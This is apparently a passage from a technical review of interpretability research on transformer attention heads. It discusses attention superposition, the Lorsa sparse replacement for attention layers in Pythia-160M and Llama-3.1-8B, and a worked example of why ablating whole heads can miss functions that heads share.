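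At least one head seems to perform a single function rather than several separate ones. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. On other text, it finds and copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant. The marks for different tasks have little in common in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them close together. Their best guess is that this is one general function that needs many dimensions, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test. If they are right, splitting the head into smaller parts would hide what it does.

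### Functions spread over several heads

Several heads might also share a function, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suppose that an attention layer contains many small units, more than it has heads, and that each unit moves one kind of information. One head would then contain parts of several units, and a unit might be spread across several heads.

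To look for the units, they trained a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa. It has hundreds of times as many heads as the original, but each can write along only one direction, and only a few are active at a time:

| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

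The replacement reads the same stream vectors as the original layer and learns to predict its output. The activity of one Lorsa head at position $i$ is a single number,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^\top x_j)$$

where $w_v$ is the one direction it reads, and each term shows how much came from position $j$. The head then writes $z_i$ times its output direction.

About 25% of the units that He and colleagues found with Lorsa were spread over several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in the same layer contribute to it almost equally. A language model could interpret the units about as well as features from a standard method. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

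In Llama-3.1-8B, the units also split the work of retrieving a number. To answer "36+62=", the model has to bring both numbers to the final position. One unit responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Without the third unit, 34 and 35 would also fit. None of these units retrieves the number alone, but none has to read another's output, because a later component can combine what they write.

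Luger and colleagues nevertheless say that they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. He and colleagues count a unit as spread out if several heads contribute to it, whereas for attention superposition Luger and colleagues require a behaviour that can be understood only by combining several heads. The unit for "you" doesn't meet the second standard, because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. Both may copy repeated words of every kind, and Lorsa's training may split that general ability into separate units for "you", last names and so on, because it allows each unit only one output direction.

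Lorsa also doesn't reproduce the layer exactly, and its errors resemble those of standard feature-learning methods on the same tokens, so both may miss the same part of the computation. Most of its heads are inactive. Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads have to share their query and key matrices, because smaller or separate matrices worked badly or took too much compute. The units are therefore narrow in what they write but not in how they choose where to attend, which is the harder part of retrieval. Early attempts by He and colleagues to find units that change each other's queries or keys, as previous-token and induction heads do, also failed. There is good evidence for such links between whole heads, so the failure probably reflects a limit of the method rather than a lack of such links in the model.

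### Parts smaller than a head and shared between heads

These findings suggest a third position, that functions belong to parts of heads, and a head is just where several of these parts are located. The independent-heads and coordinated-heads views disagree about how heads relate, but both assign functions to whole heads.

Ablation of whole heads can't always detect the difference. Take two invented models in which heads A and B copy names and numbers from the prompt, and where copying the right item adds 6 to the logit difference. In the first model, A copies names and B copies numbers. In the second, each head does half of both jobs:

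| Model and prompt | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, names | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Separate jobs, numbers | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared jobs, names | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared jobs, numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The interaction is zero in every case, so both models pass the main test of the independent-heads view. Even the single losses are identical when averaged over the two kinds of prompt. But in the second model neither head has a function of its own, and it would be equally wrong to call A a retrieval head for names or for numbers.

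Sharing can also make heads interact without communicating. If a head stores parts of many functions, the parts that don't apply to a given prompt will add interference to its output, and other heads may have learned to cancel that interference. The small models that stored 12,800 associations in eight heads may have worked this way.

The third position allows for serial dependencies, which would hold between parts of heads. For example, the signal from L8H6 to L9H9 uses one component out of 64, and deleting only that component weakens the effect while leaving the rest of L8H6 in place. A dependency like this may look weak or vary from prompt to prompt when measured between whole heads, even if the link between the parts is strong and stable.
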